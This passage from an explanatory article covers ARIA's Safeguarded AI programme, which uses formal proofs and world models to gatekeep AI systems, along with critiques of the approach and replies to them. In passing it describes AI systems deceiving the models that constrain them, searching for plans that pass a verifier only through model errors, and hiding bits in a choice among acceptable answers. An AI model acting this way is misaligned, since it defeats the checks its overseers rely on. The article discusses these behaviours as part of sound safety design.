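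ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and moved the focus to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. But ARIA says events have disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in late 2027, and Dalrymple is an adviser.

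The programme now has two areas, tooling and applications. Tooling covers theory, software infrastructure, ways for people and AI to work on models together, and social questions such as who decides what risk is acceptable. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which together are supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the new languages. These languages should be able to describe systems that mix software, physical motion, chance and neural networks.

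The published results are still far from the original aim, and ARIA's programme pages don't list a powerful AI system working behind a gatekeeper. In one project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems. In cybersecurity, ARIA has closed a first call for proposals but has not yet announced the winners. A second, rolling call asks teams to build security software with computer-checked proofs, which a separate team will then attack.

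ARIA cancelled the second round before anyone could try to build world models of physical systems, so the change of direction doesn't show that such models are impossible. The programme will now produce less evidence on the question than ARIA originally planned.

### What cheap proofs leave to people

Specialists used to take a long time to prove anything about even simple software. AI is removing this obstacle. Ammann reported that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in about a year, and AI systems have since become much better at proofs.

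Proofs are a good thing to ask for from an untrusted AI system because they are hard to find but easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so nobody has to trust or even understand the system that found it. A proof is also harder to cheat on than a set of tests because it has to cover every case.

The same division of labour can work for physical systems. To show that a controller keeps a machine stable, an AI system can look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that behaves like energy and keeps falling until the machine settles. Finding one can be very hard, but a small program can check it with much less computation.

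Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will come to rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for one such assumption. If a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

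With ε at one in a thousand and n at 1,000, this is only 37%, even with a flawless proof. With ε at one in ten thousand, it is 90%. Better theorem provers don't reduce ε, and someone has to estimate it from evidence about the world.

The gap between model and world is smallest for software, because a program is a mathematical object. In an earlier project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can make software secure, but the proofs did not cover whether the helicopter could crash.

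AI can also help write the world models and specifications, for example by looking for cases an expert has overlooked. But Ammann opposes automating this work completely, because an AI system's mistakes, or its attempts to deceive, could end up in the model that is supposed to constrain it.

### Whether the physical world can be modelled well enough

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes and answers, argues that the proposal promises far more than proofs can deliver. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof covered only the program's internal design, not the landing, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. Dickson expects guarantees about AI in the physical world to apply at best to rough approximations over short periods. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate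 a new virus and a human body in molecular detail to predict precisely whether the virus is harmful.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Biologists, for example, don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

More capable AI makes this objection stronger. A system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find one that passes only because the world model contains a mistake. A world model that is accurate enough to check ordinary plans may therefore not be accurate enough to check plans found by such a search.

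The proponents reply that the model only has to be conservative, like the model a shield uses. A proof can rely on a temperature staying below 50 degrees without anyone knowing the exact temperature or starting conditions. Martinez Suñe also points out that the proposal requires a limit on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero.

Ammann argues that guarantees over short periods can be enough if the system has a simple, cautious backup controller. The verifier then only needs to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next few actions, as in the braking example. A runtime monitor can also compare events with the world model's predictions and switch to the backup when they diverge.

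A commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both correct and informative, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This second objection seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can reveal that the model is wrong. Finding the error helps only if there is still time to act, which may be possible when a grid starts to drift but not after a virus has been released.

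The first point is harder to answer, since cautious shields often left the taxiing aircraft stuck. It is an empirical question whether a model of a whole power grid can be cautious enough to be correct and still permit useful actions, and Ammann's reply gives no example on that scale. Its example of a good abstraction comes from the simulation in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot. The simulation represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but the model's error has no proven limit.

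Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is plausible, but that model could be inside the AI system, in a form nobody can read or check.

Dickson also points out a difficulty with auditing, which is that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that people would also need to be sure nobody had tampered with the hardware.

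### Narrow tasks and open-ended ones

The two sides largely agree about chatbots. Dickson doubts that anyone will prove that a chatbot never misinforms people. Even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, so a specification would have to cover how each reader might use each reply. Ammann also considers the approach unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

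Ammann intends the proposal for AI systems that may be capable of manipulating people, but another commenter asks how anyone could write a cautious model of human psychology. Ammann would instead restrict what the system can communicate. If a proof shows that a solution is both correct and the only one, the system can either give that solution or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. Many useful tasks have more than one good solution, and for those Ammann suggests limiting how much choice the system has. With eight acceptable delivery schedules, for instance, the system could hide up to three bits in its selection. This approach avoids modelling psychology, but it excludes tasks such as open conversation.

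Hatfield-Dodds expects people to keep using general AI systems for whatever verified software does less well, so the risks of those systems would remain. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together protect power, water and computer networks, which would limit the damage a hostile person or AI system could do. ARIA's cybersecurity projects could provide evidence for this. A verified firewall could make it harder to break into a power company's network, but building one wouldn't show whether anyone can model the grid well enough to let an AI system run it.
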